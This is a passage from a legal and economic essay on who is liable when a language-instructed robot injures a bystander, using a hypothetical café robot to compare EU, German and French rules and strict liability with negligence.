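Free and open-source software is exempt if someone develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. Supply is commercial if the supplier charges a price or collects personal data for most purposes other than improving the software. A university lab that posts a robot model online would normally be exempt. If a robot maker then built that model into its product, only the maker would be liable for the model's defects. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives a model away to attract paying customers. Januschewsky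 suspects that a business context matters more than whether the software is free. If so, companies like Physical Intelligence, whose openpi software is free to download, might not be exempt.

### When a robot that learns or updates is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test concerns the public at large, so it does not matter what the café expected when it leased the robot. It resembles the American consumer-expectation test, but without California's limit on its use. The visitor does not have to identify a safer alternative design, although evidence that a collision filter would have prevented the scald would help. The existence of a better robot does not by itself prove a defect.

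Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, including lapses of concentration and the behaviour of children, which the preamble mentions. A user telling a robot to hurry is at least as predictable. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so the defence that protected the carmaker in Taizhou would be much weaker under EU law.

Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer can't escape liability just by saying that nobody could have predicted the robot's route. But the visitor must still show that taking this route fell short of the safety people are entitled to expect, because an unexpected movement can still be safe.

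Under the old law, courts judged a product as it was when the maker first sold it. Under the new Directive, they also consider changes to the product for as long as the maker controls it, and being able to send it software updates counts as control. Most language-instructed robots will therefore stay under their makers' control throughout their working lives. If an overnight update made the café's robot worse at noticing seated people, the maker could not defend itself by showing that the robot had been safe when the café leased it.

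The maker can also be liable for injuries caused by its failure to supply an update needed for safety, although the Directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates.

If the maker sent a fix and the café ignored it, the maker's liability should depend on when the defect arose. Under the preamble, the maker is not liable if a new cybersecurity weakness caused the harm and the owner had failed to install the patch. But if the robot already detected people poorly when it was first sold, the café's failure to install an update seems to count as a third party's carelessness, which does not reduce what the maker owes the visitor.

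The preamble allows a court to treat a product as defective without examining that unit if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, which could become important for robots. This comes from litigation over pacemakers, and the preamble links it to products that people expect to be especially safe. A court might not put a robot waiter in that group. But robots running the same version of a model share its errors more exactly than pacemakers share a faulty part, so one victim's success should make the next claim easier even without a formal rule.

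### Whom the visitor can sue

| Company | When it is liable | Its particular defence |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | The robot was defective, even if the fault lay in a component the maker chose | The defect arose later and outside the maker's control |
| Model developer | The model was defective and made the robot defective | The fault lay in the robot's design or in the maker's instructions |
| Integrator | It substantially modified the robot outside the maker's control and then supplied it or put it into service | The defect was in a part it had not changed |
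| Importer | The robot or the defective component came from a maker outside the EU | It did not bring the product onto the EU market |
| Leasing company, as a distributor | Nobody can identify a responsible company in the EU, and it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked | It names one in time |

The importer matters because many humanoids come from China. If the maker has neither an importer nor an authorised representative in the EU, the visitor can claim against a fulfilment company, which provides services such as storing and dispatching the robot. An online marketplace can also be liable, in the same way as a distributor, if it made the robot look like its own product and cannot name the company behind it.

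The model developer could use its defence if, for example, the robot's maker had used a planner meant for slow indoor tasks to control a fast walking robot.

The Directive borrows its test of substantial modification from product safety law, so the answer for the integrator should usually be the same as under the Machinery Regulation. If the integrator only chose a higher speed that the maker offered, the maker would have to justify offering that speed.

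Liability under the Directive is joint and several, so the integrator's bankruptcy would not reduce the visitor's compensation. A robot maker that paid the full amount could seek contribution from the others under national law. However, the Directive lets a maker agree to waive that right against a software developer that was a micro or small enterprise when it supplied the software. Such an agreement does not affect the visitor.

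The Directive also does not let the maker pay less because a third party, such as the employee who said "quickly", contributed to the harm. In a case like *Benavides*, a court that found the car defective under the Directive could have made Tesla pay all the compensation instead of one third.

Only the fault of the victim, or of someone the victim is responsible for, can reduce the award. This could help injured children, since children are not responsible for their parents. In Chaozhou, the guardian's carelessness halved the family's compensation. In the EU, similar carelessness should not reduce a child's claim against a robot maker, although the maker might seek a contribution from the parents.

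### Getting the evidence

Once the visitor has sued and presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has. A phone video, a medical report and the café's account of the instruction might be enough. The court can then order the maker to produce the robot's logs, the exact model version and the results of safety tests.

The court can also require the maker to present this material in an understandable form, even if that means creating a new document. For example, if the raw record is thousands of rows of motor commands, a useful disclosure would be a timeline of what the cameras recorded, when the planner received each image and when the robot began to brake.

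This disclosure duty is a big change in countries where claimants have had little access to their opponents' files. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the duty goes beyond its existing rules, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), which also warns companies that many member states do not protect communications with in-house lawyers from disclosure.

Courts may order only necessary and proportionate disclosure, and they must protect trade secrets, for example by letting only a few people see an unredacted document. The duty to disclose covers only the defendant. If the visitor sues the robot maker but the planner's records are on the model developer's servers, national rules determine whether the developer has to hand them over. The visitor should therefore consider suing both companies.

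### When a court presumes a defect or its cause

The Directive contains five presumptions. The defendant can try to disprove any of them.

If the maker fails to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, the court presumes that the robot was defective. Without this rule, a maker whose log showed that the robot had never detected the visitor might withhold the log. The presumption may not apply if the maker deleted the log before the visitor sued, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence the defendant still has. National rules on destroyed evidence would then matter.

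The court presumes a defect if the injured bystander shows that the robot breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm that occurred. The clearest example would be a robot without working person detection, but the preamble to the Product Liability Directive also includes products that lack the legally required means of recording their operation.

A product is presumed defective if an **obvious malfunction** caused the injury. The preamble gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. Like the American inference from the accident itself, this presumption should help the bystander if the café's robot toppled over while standing still, but probably not after an ordinary collision.

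If the visitor establishes that the robot was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm. A robot with a broken person detector, for example, will typically walk into people. The link is less obvious if the defect was in how the robot understood speech, because the visitor might have stepped into its path whatever instruction the robot had heard. The Directive doesn't make clear whether this presumption also applies when the court has only presumed the defect.

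**Excessive difficulty.** This presumption should be the most useful when the robot runs on a learned model. It applies if the visitor shows that the defect or the causal link is likely, but would have excessive difficulty proving it even after disclosure. The preamble lists machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and under it claimants need not explain how an AI system works or why its features make proof hard.

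This could make a difference to the visitor's claim. In the invented simulation from the American claim, moving slowly near people prevented 80% of collisions. That might be enough in an American civil court. A German judge normally has to be firmly convinced, and might not be if one collision in five would have happened anyway. But 80% should comfortably make the causal link likely. The visitor would still have to show that failing to slow down made the robot defective, or at least that it probably did.

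The maker could try to rebut the presumption with its own replay. If the replay showed that the robot detected the visitor immediately and began braking, but the visitor stepped backwards too late for any humanoid to stop, the claim might fail.

Businesses worry about how courts will apply these presumptions. The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on them, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. Under the Directive's preamble, the presumptions do not reverse the burden of proof, but the effect on the maker may be much the same once a judge accepts that the technology is too complex for the victim to investigate. That seems fair, because the maker, unlike the victim, can run the model again. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording less demanding than "excessive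 difficulties", which may conflict with the Directive.

### What the makers can argue

A maker is not liable if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the robot went on the market. This defence fails if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within the maker's control. It can still help with mechanical damage, such as a gripper that the café's staff bent. A maker also has a defence if obeying the law caused the defect, but this would rarely help.

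The most debated defence is the development risk defence, which concerns risks that science could not have discovered. The maker must prove that, while the robot was on the market and under the maker's control, even the most advanced accessible knowledge would not have revealed the defect. It doesn't matter what the maker's own engineers knew.

If the maker argues that nobody could have discovered the defect, the court should ask whether anyone could have discovered that the robot was unreliable around people, not whether anyone could have found the exact combination of lighting, furniture and phrasing that made the model fail. Almost every error by a learned model is unique if someone describes it in enough detail, so accepting the narrower test would weaken the Directive considerably. *Tripwire* and *HazardArena* have already documented this kind of unreliability, so the defence should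 fail for ordinary collisions. It might succeed if the cause was an unknown kind of failure, but the maker would also have to explain why later reports from other robots had not revealed it.

Member states may restrict this defence, or continue to exclude it if their existing law already does. Reed Smith reports that Finland will keep excluding it, while Germany retains it except for genetically engineered products. A bystander scalded because of the same undiscoverable error could therefore be compensated in Finland but not in Germany.

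No contract can limit the makers' liability to the visitor, and national law cannot cap it. The visitor has three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible, but the Machinery Regulation requires some decision records to remain available for only one year. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the robot went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

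### Older robots and late countries

The new rules cover products that first went on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. According to Reed Smith, a correction changed the date from 9 December in the original text. A robot sold earlier remains under the 1985 directive even if it scalds someone in 2029, so the victim could not rely on the new disclosure duty or the new presumptions.

Updates may bring some older robots under the new rules. The preamble treats a substantially modified product as a new one, and a software update or continued learning can count as such a modification, though a minor bug fix would not. If the maker of a 2025 robot replaced its model in 2027 and greatly changed what the robot could do, the visitor could argue that the new rules applied.

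Victims cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company, because member states have to turn it into national law first. Januschewsky reports that the German parliament, the Bundestag, passed its version on 8 October 2026 and that it became law when it was published on 27 October. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, describes it as the first comprehensive reform of German product liability since 1989 and expects that courts will have to work out when a software error justifies compensation. Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had turned the Directive into national law earlier.

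Other countries will miss the deadline or come very close to it. On 4 December, Januschewsky found that Austria had published a draft but had not yet sent a bill to parliament. In late summer, Reed Smith found no published draft in France or Ireland and no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Some of these countries may have made progress since.

If a country is late in adopting the Directive, its judges must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allows, but they cannot create a disclosure duty that contradicts national law. Victims who lose money because of the delay may be able to recover it from the state in a second lawsuit. The Commission can also take late countries to court. In September it sent first warning letters over several other overdue directives, giving governments two months to reply (The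 Brussels Times, *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms*, 2026).

Under the EU's Rome II regulation, a court hearing a product liability claim generally starts with the law of the victim's home country if the product was also on sale there, even if the accident happened elsewhere. A Spanish tourist scalded in Munich might therefore have to rely on Spain's old rules against the robot maker and on German law against the café.

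### Suing the café in Germany

The Product Liability Directive leaves claims against a business that merely uses a robot to national law, which can make the business liable even without fault. The EU's highest court confirmed this in 2011, under the old directive, after a heated mattress burned a 13-year-old boy during surgery in Besançon, France. French law made the hospital liable without fault for its defective equipment, and the court allowed this because the hospital had used the mattress rather than made it.

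German law generally makes people liable only if they were at fault. Under section 823 of the Civil Code, a person who intentionally or carelessly injures someone must pay compensation, and the victim normally must prove the carelessness. A business must also take reasonable precautions against dangers it creates. The visitor would rely on much the same evidence as in an American negligence claim.

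The employee's instruction to the robot may help an injured bystander's claim less in the EU than in the United States. A German employer can avoid tort liability for an employee's act by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully, a defense that an American employer would not have.

A visitor who ordered a coffee, or came in intending to, would have a stronger claim in contract than in tort. The café has a duty to protect its customers from injury, and once a customer proves a breach of that duty, the café must show that it was not at fault. It is also liable for an employee's carelessness as if it were its own. A courier who came in only to drop off a parcel may have to rely on tort, even though the robot is just as dangerous to the courier as to a customer.

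Germany imposes strict liability on the keepers of some dangerous things, such as cars, but only if a statute provides for it. Keepers of e-scooters, for example, were exempt from the strict rule for cars because the scooters are too slow. The government then proposed keeper liability for e-scooters to make it easier for injured people to claim (Hausding, 2026, *Regelung für Schadensersatzansprüche bei Unfällen mit E-Rollern*), and the Bundestag passed the bill in July 2026. Germany could do the same for robots in public places. Until it does, its courts are unlikely to extend the rules for cars to a humanoid waiter.

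### Suing the café in France

French law is much tougher on operators. Article 1242 of the Civil Code makes people liable for harm caused by things in their custody. In 1930, in a case about a girl injured by a lorry, France's highest civil court ruled that custodians cannot escape liability by proving they were careful. The custodian is whoever has the use, direction and control of the thing, who need not be its owner. In 1941 the same court held that a man whose car had been stolen was not liable for the death the thief caused with it.

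The café uses the robot and decides where it goes, so it would normally be the custodian even though it leases the machine. The employee would not be the custodian, because they were controlling the robot on the café's behalf. If the robot was moving when it touched the visitor, the court would presume that it played an active part in causing the harm. The visitor would not have to prove a defect, a careless instruction or anything about the model.

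The café could still argue that the visitor's carelessness contributed to the accident, which can reduce the award. It could avoid liability entirely if an external event that it could neither foresee nor resist caused the accident. An error in the robot's own software does not count as external, even if the café could not have foreseen it.

The café's best argument may be that it did not control the robot. French courts have sometimes distinguished between custody of how a thing is used and custody of its internal structure, following a 1950s case about exploding oxygen cylinders. The café could say that it controlled the robot's tasks while the maker controlled the model, especially if an update had changed the robot's behaviour overnight. This would be a reasonable way to divide the loss between the two companies, but a poor reason for rejecting the visitor's claim against the café, because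 the visitor would then face the technical dispute that the custody rule normally avoids.

Under French law, someone with a contract generally cannot sue in tort for a breach of that contract. A paying customer may therefore have to rely on the café's contractual duty of safety, which can require proof that the café was careless. The courier with the parcel could use the custody rule, and so might be better off than the customer, the reverse of the position in Germany.

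In a private home, the household would usually be the custodian. A dinner guest would probably not become the custodian just by asking the robot to bring the soup, but might by taking the controls and sending it into the street.

### The EU proposals to help victims

The European Parliament first asked for EU-wide rules in a February 2017 resolution on robots and civil law, which called on the Commission to consider strict liability, compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Parliament also suggested that liability should depend on how much instruction a robot had received and how autonomous it was, so that whoever had trained a highly autonomous robot would bear more responsibility. In the café case, that would have tended to place responsibility on the model developer rather than the employee.

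The resolution became famous for another idea, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter in 2018, and the Parliament later dropped the idea.

In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed a regulation aimed at operators. It would have made operators of the high-risk AI systems listed in its annex strictly liable and required them to have insurance. It would have capped compensation for death or injury at €2 million. Operators of other AI systems would have had to prove that they were not at fault. Either way, the café visitor would have been in a stronger position than under ordinary German tort law. The proposal also treated a company that kept providing data and essential support as an operator, so the visitor might have been able to sue the model developer as well as the café.

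The Commission's more cautious proposal, the AI Liability Directive of September 2022, kept the requirement of fault but made parts of it easier to prove. A court could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing harm, even before the victim sued. If a defendant refused such an order, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty of care.

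The proposal's other main rule was a presumption of causation. The victim would have had to show that the defendant was at fault, that the fault had probably influenced the AI system's behaviour, and that this behaviour had caused the injury. The court would then have presumed that the fault caused the behaviour, unless the defendant disproved it.

Suppose the café's manual told staff never to hurry the robot when it was carrying hot liquid. The employee's "quickly" would have been evidence of fault, and it was reasonably likely to have influenced the robot's speed or route. The visitor would have had to prove that the robot's movement caused the scald, but not that the robot would have moved differently without the word. The café could have responded with a replay showing that the model chose the same path and speed with or without the word.

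The presumption would not have helped a visitor who could not show that anyone was careless. If the robot did not count as high-risk, the disclosure duty would not have applied, and the presumption would have applied only if the court considered the causal link excessively difficult to prove. Private users of AI would have had extra protection. A host who told a home robot to hurry would have faced the presumption only if they had materially interfered with how the system worked, or had failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to do so.

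Supporters thought the proposal would give victims across the EU a minimum level of help against companies that use AI, which product liability doesn't provide. Consumer groups thought it too weak because victims still had to prove fault. Industry groups argued that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already did enough. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish member of the European Parliament who prepared an opinion on the proposal, called it premature and unnecessary.

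The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not foresee an agreement, and it formally did so later that year. Axel Voss, who led the Parliament's work on the proposal, called the decision a strategic mistake that would leave people with a patchwork of national rules and benefit large technology companies.

In the café case, the critics were right that the two directives would have overlapped in claims against the robot maker, where the Product Liability Directive is already more generous to the injured person. Voss's objection is stronger for claims against the café. A German visitor who cannot prove a defect may still have to show exactly how a careless instruction affected the robot's learned model, and the Product Liability Directive's presumptions do not apply to a claim against the café.

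The Commission said it would consider another proposal or a different approach, but it does not appear to have proposed a replacement. The withdrawn text would also have required the Commission to review, after five years, whether operators of some AI systems should be strictly liable and carry compulsory insurance. Any country that wants those rules for robots now has to adopt them itself.

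## Which liability rule gives developers the best reason to invest in safety?

Liability rules decide who pays after an accident, but they also affect how hard companies try to prevent one. A robot maker that expects to pay for every injury has more reason to prevent injuries than one that expects most victims to drop their claims. Economists have studied this effect since the 1970s, mostly for cars, pollution and consumer goods. Applied to robots, their work supports strict liability for the maker when the victim is a bystander, provided that the maker can pay and the victim can collect. Scholars disagree about what to do when those conditions aren't met, and about whether strict liability would also discourage useful robots.

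### How much precaution is worth paying for

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) sets out the standard model. A company spends x on precautions, p(x) is the resulting chance of an accident, and L is the loss if one happens. The total cost to society is x + p(x)L, and the best level of care minimizes this sum. If spending can vary smoothly, the company should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

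The following figures are invented and are separate from the earlier ones for soup deliveries. They cover one robot for one year and assume that an accident costs the victim $200,000.

| Precaution | Cost | Chance of an accident | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Speed and force limits | $600 | 0.3% | $600 | $1,200 |
| Added sensing | $1,500 | 0.1% | $200 | $1,700 |

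The limits are the best choice. Added sensing would prevent more accidents, but it costs $900 more than the limits and prevents only another $400 of expected loss.

Under strict liability, the maker pays for its precautions and for every accident, so its costs are the totals in the last column. The maker fits the limits because doing so gives the lowest total, $1,200.

Negligence leads to the same choice for a different reason. If courts treat the limits as reasonable care, a maker that leaves them out can expect to pay $2,000 in damages, while one that fits them spends $600 and owes nothing if an accident still happens. Added sensing would cost $1,500 and give no further legal protection, so the maker fits only the limits. Shavell credits a 1973 article by the economist John Brown with the result that both rules produce the right amount of care.

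### Who bears the remaining $600

Even with the limits, three robots in every thousand injure someone each year, at an average cost of $600 per robot. The maker bears that cost under strict liability, while the victims bear it under negligence.

The liability rule affects how many robots companies deploy. In a competitive market, makers pass their costs on in the price, so safety and accidents add $1,200 a year to the cost of leasing a robot under strict liability and $600 under negligence. A café might gain $900 a year from a robot before these costs. Under negligence, it leases the robot and comes out $300 ahead, but the people around the robot lose $600 on average, for a combined loss of $300. Under strict liability, the café would decline the robot.

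Economists distinguish the care people take during a risky activity from the "activity level", which is how much of the activity they do. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, first developed the point that negligence leaves the activity level too high. A court can ask whether a robot had speed limits but would struggle to decide whether a town had too many robot waiters. Polinsky (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in a Market Setting*, analysed how the two rules affect prices and the number of firms in an industry.

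The problem is more serious for bystanders than for buyers. Suppose a home robot could injure only its buyer, and the buyer knew the figures in the table. The buyer would add the expected cost of injuries to the price, see that the robot with limits was $800 a year cheaper overall, and choose it even if the maker had no liability. Real buyers know less. If they know the average risk but cannot tell a safe robot from a dangerous one, no maker can charge extra for the limits, so makers will fit them only if they are liable under either rule. If buyers underestimate the average risk, only strict liability makes the price include the costs they overlook.

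Bystanders don't buy the robot, so its price doesn't include the cost of their injuries unless the law adds it. A café whose robot is known to cause accidents might lose some customers, but few people know a robot's accident rate before they sit down, and some bystanders, such as toddlers, don't choose the café.

### When the maker expects to pay only part of the loss

Strict liability works in this example because the maker expects to pay for all the losses. If it expects to pay only a share q of them, taking no precautions costs it 2,000q, while fitting the limits costs 600 + 600q. These are equal when q is 600/1,400, or about 43%, so below that share it is cheaper for the maker to take no precautions.

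| Share of losses the maker expects to pay | Strict liability: no precautions | Strict liability: limits | Negligence: no precautions | Negligence: limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2,000 | $1,200 | $2,000 | $600 |
| 40% | $800 | $840 | $800 | $600 |
| 25% | $500 | $750 | $500 | $600 |

At 40%, a strictly liable maker saves $40 by leaving out the limits, and society loses $800.

The share can fall this low because victims never sue or cannot prove their case. A victim decides whether to sue by comparing the likely award with the legal costs, and ignores how the threat of lawsuits affects the maker. In Shavell's example, a $100 harm would cost $200 to take to court. Nobody sues, so the injurer doesn't take a $1 precaution that would have prevented almost all such harm. One remedy is to raise damages in the cases that succeed. If only 40% of victims collect, raising awards from $200,000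 to $500,000 would bring the maker's expected payment per injury back to $200,000. But a judge would have to estimate how many victims never collect, and nobody has good figures on that for robots.

Raising damages beyond what a maker can pay gives it no further reason to invest in safety. A maker with $80,000 can pay only 40% of a $200,000 judgment. Economists call such a defendant "judgment-proof". It also has little reason to buy full insurance, because much of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victim.

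Shavell discusses several remedies. The law could require companies to have a minimum amount of money, but this would exclude some small firms whose robots do more good than harm. It could make a richer company liable for harm caused by a poorer one it partly controls, as a large contractor might be for a subcontractor. Or it could require insurance, which works well if the insurer can see what precautions the maker has taken. An insurer that charged $600 a year for a robot with limits and $2,000 for one without would give even a start-up with no assets the right incentive. If the insurer charged everyone the same, a fully insured maker would have no financial reason to fit the limits.

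Splitting damages among companies can also weaken their incentive to invest in safety. In the earlier café example, the robot maker was 40% to blame for the visitor's loss. If its share stayed at 40% whatever it did, it would save money by leaving out the limits. In practice, a jury can give a careless company a larger share, which restores some of the incentive. Companies that plan the robot together can also solve the problem by contract, since they all gain from keeping their combined costs low.

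As the share the maker expects to pay falls, negligence preserves its incentive to invest in safety longer than strict liability does. On these figures, the maker keeps the limits under negligence until it expects to pay less than 30%, because fitting them frees it from liability altogether. Under strict liability, fitting them only reduces the number of accidents it pays for. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* gives a larger example. A developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% risk of disaster. The disaster would cost $1 trillion with one release and $5 trillion with the other. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no legal reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might save the company. A robot maker could face a smaller version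 of this choice when it sends an update to its whole fleet.

That comparison assumes the maker expects to pay the same share under both rules, which is unlikely when the robot runs on a learned model. A victim has more to prove under negligence. Suppose 60% of victims could collect under strict liability but only 25% under negligence. Under strict liability, the maker would fit the limits, because its expected total cost would be $960 with them and $1,200 without them. Under negligence, it would leave them out, because its expected total cost would be $600 with them and $500 without them.

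Negligence also depends on courts knowing what reasonable care is. If a court mistakenly required added sensing, little harm would follow, because the maker would fit the limits and pay damages ($1,200) rather than comply ($1,500). But if a court mistakenly accepted a robot with no precautions, the maker would fit none. The second mistake seems a real risk with a new machine, because a judge may have little to compare it with except other companies' equally unprotected robots.

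### The main proposals

In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue proposes that makers and deployers pay for every physical injury arising from the use of their AI systems, including robots. They would pay fixed benefits through a federal scheme like workers' compensation, which would replace state tort claims. Logue would use the scheme where the business can prevent harm most cheaply, consumers do not respond to financial incentives, and insurers can cover the remaining risk.

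Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues against the American rule that limits strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to uncommon ones. That rule would exclude humanoid waiters once they became common, which is when they would injure the most people. Henson (2024), in *‘I am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds’*, proposes treating AI as abnormally dangerous and adding umbrella insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on compensation for nuclear accidents.

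Ramakrishnan defends negligence for general-purpose models, but would let a jury infer carelessness without more evidence if a model clearly malfunctions. Rachum-Twaig (2020), in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway*, suggests another way to help victims. The law would set out basic duties, such as monitoring robots, building in emergency brakes and supplying patches, and presume that a company was negligent if it failed to meet them. Both ideas would raise the share of losses that careless makers expect to pay.

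Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, argues against strict liability for all AI harm because AI activities differ too much for a single rule. An AI treadmill, for example, is far less dangerous than an AI demolition robot. Henderson adds that negligence and product liability have worked for new technologies before, that legislators can write special rules for potential catastrophes, and that insurance can compensate most people whose injuries are nobody's fault. Henderson also sees no theory of tort law that would justify a separate liability system for AI. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, likewise expect different rules to suit different uses.

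The first argument is strong against a rule for every AI product, but it has little force against Logue's proposal, which excludes financial and legal AI. Logue also says the same three conditions should apply to any product or service that causes physical harm, which answers much of the complaint about a separate system for AI. Insurance for blameless accidents may compensate the café visitor, but if the visitor's own insurer pays, the maker still doesn't pay the remaining $600.

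In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld raises a different objection to strict liability, based on its cost. Many victims already have health insurance, but customers would also pay, through higher prices, for the maker's insurance against the same injuries. This extra cost could exceed the value of the added safety.

On the invented figures, the answer depends on whether negligence already works. If it does, strict liability doesn't make the robot safer. Its only benefit is to discourage some deployments, and the cost of duplicated insurance could easily outweigh that. If problems of proof have led makers to leave out the limits, strict liability is worth $800 per robot. Shavell cites estimates that the American liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar victims receive. Even if paying out $600 cost another $600, strict liability would still be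 worthwhile.

Two other proposals address weaknesses in the ordinary rules. In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) propose that careless users and victims bear the losses they cause, and that the maker bear the rest. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would add punitive damages for disasters too large for anyone to compensate.

### Paying early for uninsurable disasters

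Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* addresses an extreme version of the judgment-proof problem, in which an AI system could cause a catastrophe that would bankrupt its developer or leave no courts to hear the claims. The threat of paying damages afterwards then gives the developer almost no reason to prevent the catastrophe. Weil therefore proposes that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases where compensation is still practical, so that developers pay some of the expected cost earlier.

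Suppose a company's robots injure 30 people a year. Each year there is also a one in 10,000 chance that a fleet-wide fault causes $48 billion more harm than the company could pay for. The company ignores that excess, although its expected cost is $4.8 million a year. Adding $160,000 to each of the 30 ordinary awards would make the company take that cost into account.

Companies might respond to extra damages by preventing small accidents without reducing the large, uninsurable risk. Weil concedes this in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and wants the extra damages to depend heavily on how much preventing the small accident would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If the café robot scalded someone because it walked too fast, the company should pay little or nothing extra. It might pay a lot extra if the robot had ignored a stop command, because the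 same fault in thousands of robots could be disastrous.

No court could say with confidence whether the risk of a fleet-wide disaster is one in 10,000 or one in a million, yet the punitive award would differ by a factor of 100 between the two. Weil's framework also includes strict liability and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026). For most robot injuries, these probably matter more than punitive damages.

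### When the robot has countless uses

Ramakrishnan thinks general-purpose AI makes strict liability especially unattractive. A developer cannot foresee everything that people will do with its model, so it cannot easily insure against the results. The developer may also make the model refuse useful tasks. Suppose the café's robot could help up a customer who had fallen. The maker earns nothing extra when the robot helps, but under strict liability it would pay if the attempt caused an injury, so it might train the robot to stand back. Under negligence, the maker would pay only if it had been unreasonable to let the robot try.

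The usual reply is to keep strict liability and subsidise activities that benefit other people. Shavell gives this reply, as does Weil (2024) in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change how the robot handles a particular request. A tax credit for robotics would make the company richer, but the company would still save money by having the robot ignore the fallen customer. Only a subsidy for that kind of help would change the company's decision, and no government could write one for every useful thing a robot might do.

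This is a good objection, but it applies less often to robot tasks than to chatbot answers. The café gets most of the benefit of having soup carried and pays for it, so the maker can recover the expected cost of scalds through the lease. The maker could also charge more for carrying soup than for carrying napkins.

Some of Ramakrishnan's other examples involve models that teach someone to hack or help a criminal send emails. It would be unreasonable to hold a robot's maker liable for everything that follows from a task, such as a fire that starts because the robot delivered fireworks to a teenager. A rule limited to injuries from the robot's own movements would exclude the fire but still cover the café visitor.

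A general-purpose robot also complicates Henderson's distinction between treadmills and demolition robots, because one humanoid might do both gentle and dangerous work on the same day. Courts would have to classify the task instead of the machine. Negligence already allows this, since reasonable care depends on the circumstances. The basic duties that Rachum-Twaig proposes avoid the need to classify tasks, because an emergency brake is useful whatever the robot is doing.

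Logue's scheme avoids the need to predict each use, but it depends on the injuries being insurable, which could fail for robots. Logue supports the scheme for physical injuries because they tend to happen independently, and rejects it for investment advice because a market crash hurts many customers at once. Robots that share a model could cause both isolated and simultaneous injuries. A single collision is easy to insure, but an update that makes 50,000 robots worse at noticing children could lead to many injuries at once.

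### When users can also take care

If the maker always paid, the café would have less reason to train its staff or put a lid on the soup. Guerra and colleagues try to give everyone a reason to be careful:

| | Visitor was careful | Visitor was careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Café was careful** | Robot maker pays | Visitor bears the loss |
| **Café was careless** | Café pays | Café, visitor or both, depending on the negligence rule |

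Parisi confirms in *Liability or no liability?* that the maker would pay in the top left case even if the robot had no defect. The café visitor would then be much better off than under current American law.

The maker could also charge for accidents according to use. If the remaining accidents cost $600 per robot and a typical café made 6,000 deliveries a year, the maker could charge ten cents per delivery. A café that used its robot twice as much would pay twice as much towards accidents, which gives it a reason not to use the robot for trivial jobs. The maker would have a reason to offer free updates, or to lease robots instead of selling them so that it could replace old and dangerous ones. For cases where the maker has gone out of business, Guerra and colleagues suggest treating the use of an obsolete robot as negligence in itself, or having inspectors withdraw its approval.

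A careful maker would want good records too, because proof that the user was careless would free it from liability. Its logs could be better than those most victims can obtain today. But the maker would choose what to record, and might keep the user's exact instruction, including a word like "quickly", while recording very little about why the model ignored a customer.

The rule has a more serious weakness for robots that take spoken orders. In the model, the threat of liability makes users careful, so the maker pays for nearly all the remaining accidents. In practice, people give hurried and careless instructions even when they might have to pay. If courts blamed users for 60% of accidents, the maker would expect to pay for only 40%, and on the invented figures it would leave out the speed and force limits. It would have little reason to build a robot that copes safely with foolish orders,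 which may be one of the most valuable precautions. Keeping the maker partly liable for foreseeable carelessness, as product liability often does now, would reduce this problem.

A careless user may also have no money. In 2005, the economists Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier proposed that the maker pay whatever a bankrupt user cannot, a rule that Guerra and colleagues distinguish from their own. Using both rules for injuries in private homes would make bystanders safer and give the maker a reason to sell to users with insurance.

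Logue is less hopeful about influencing consumers, because people misjudge risks and their health and disability insurers do not charge them more for owning a dangerous product. That may be true of households, but Logue's scheme would cover deployers as well as makers, and a deployer such as a café can respond to costs. To keep the café careful, the scheme would have to charge it more after accidents that its own staff could have prevented.

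Ordinary negligence, which Henderson and Ramakrishnan favour, already gives users a reason to take care. But if the café, the maker and the injured visitor were all careful, the visitor bears the loss. Punitive damages like Weil's would affect users least, since a careless order to hurry usually provides little evidence about the risk of a fleet-wide disaster.

### When safety research helps competitors

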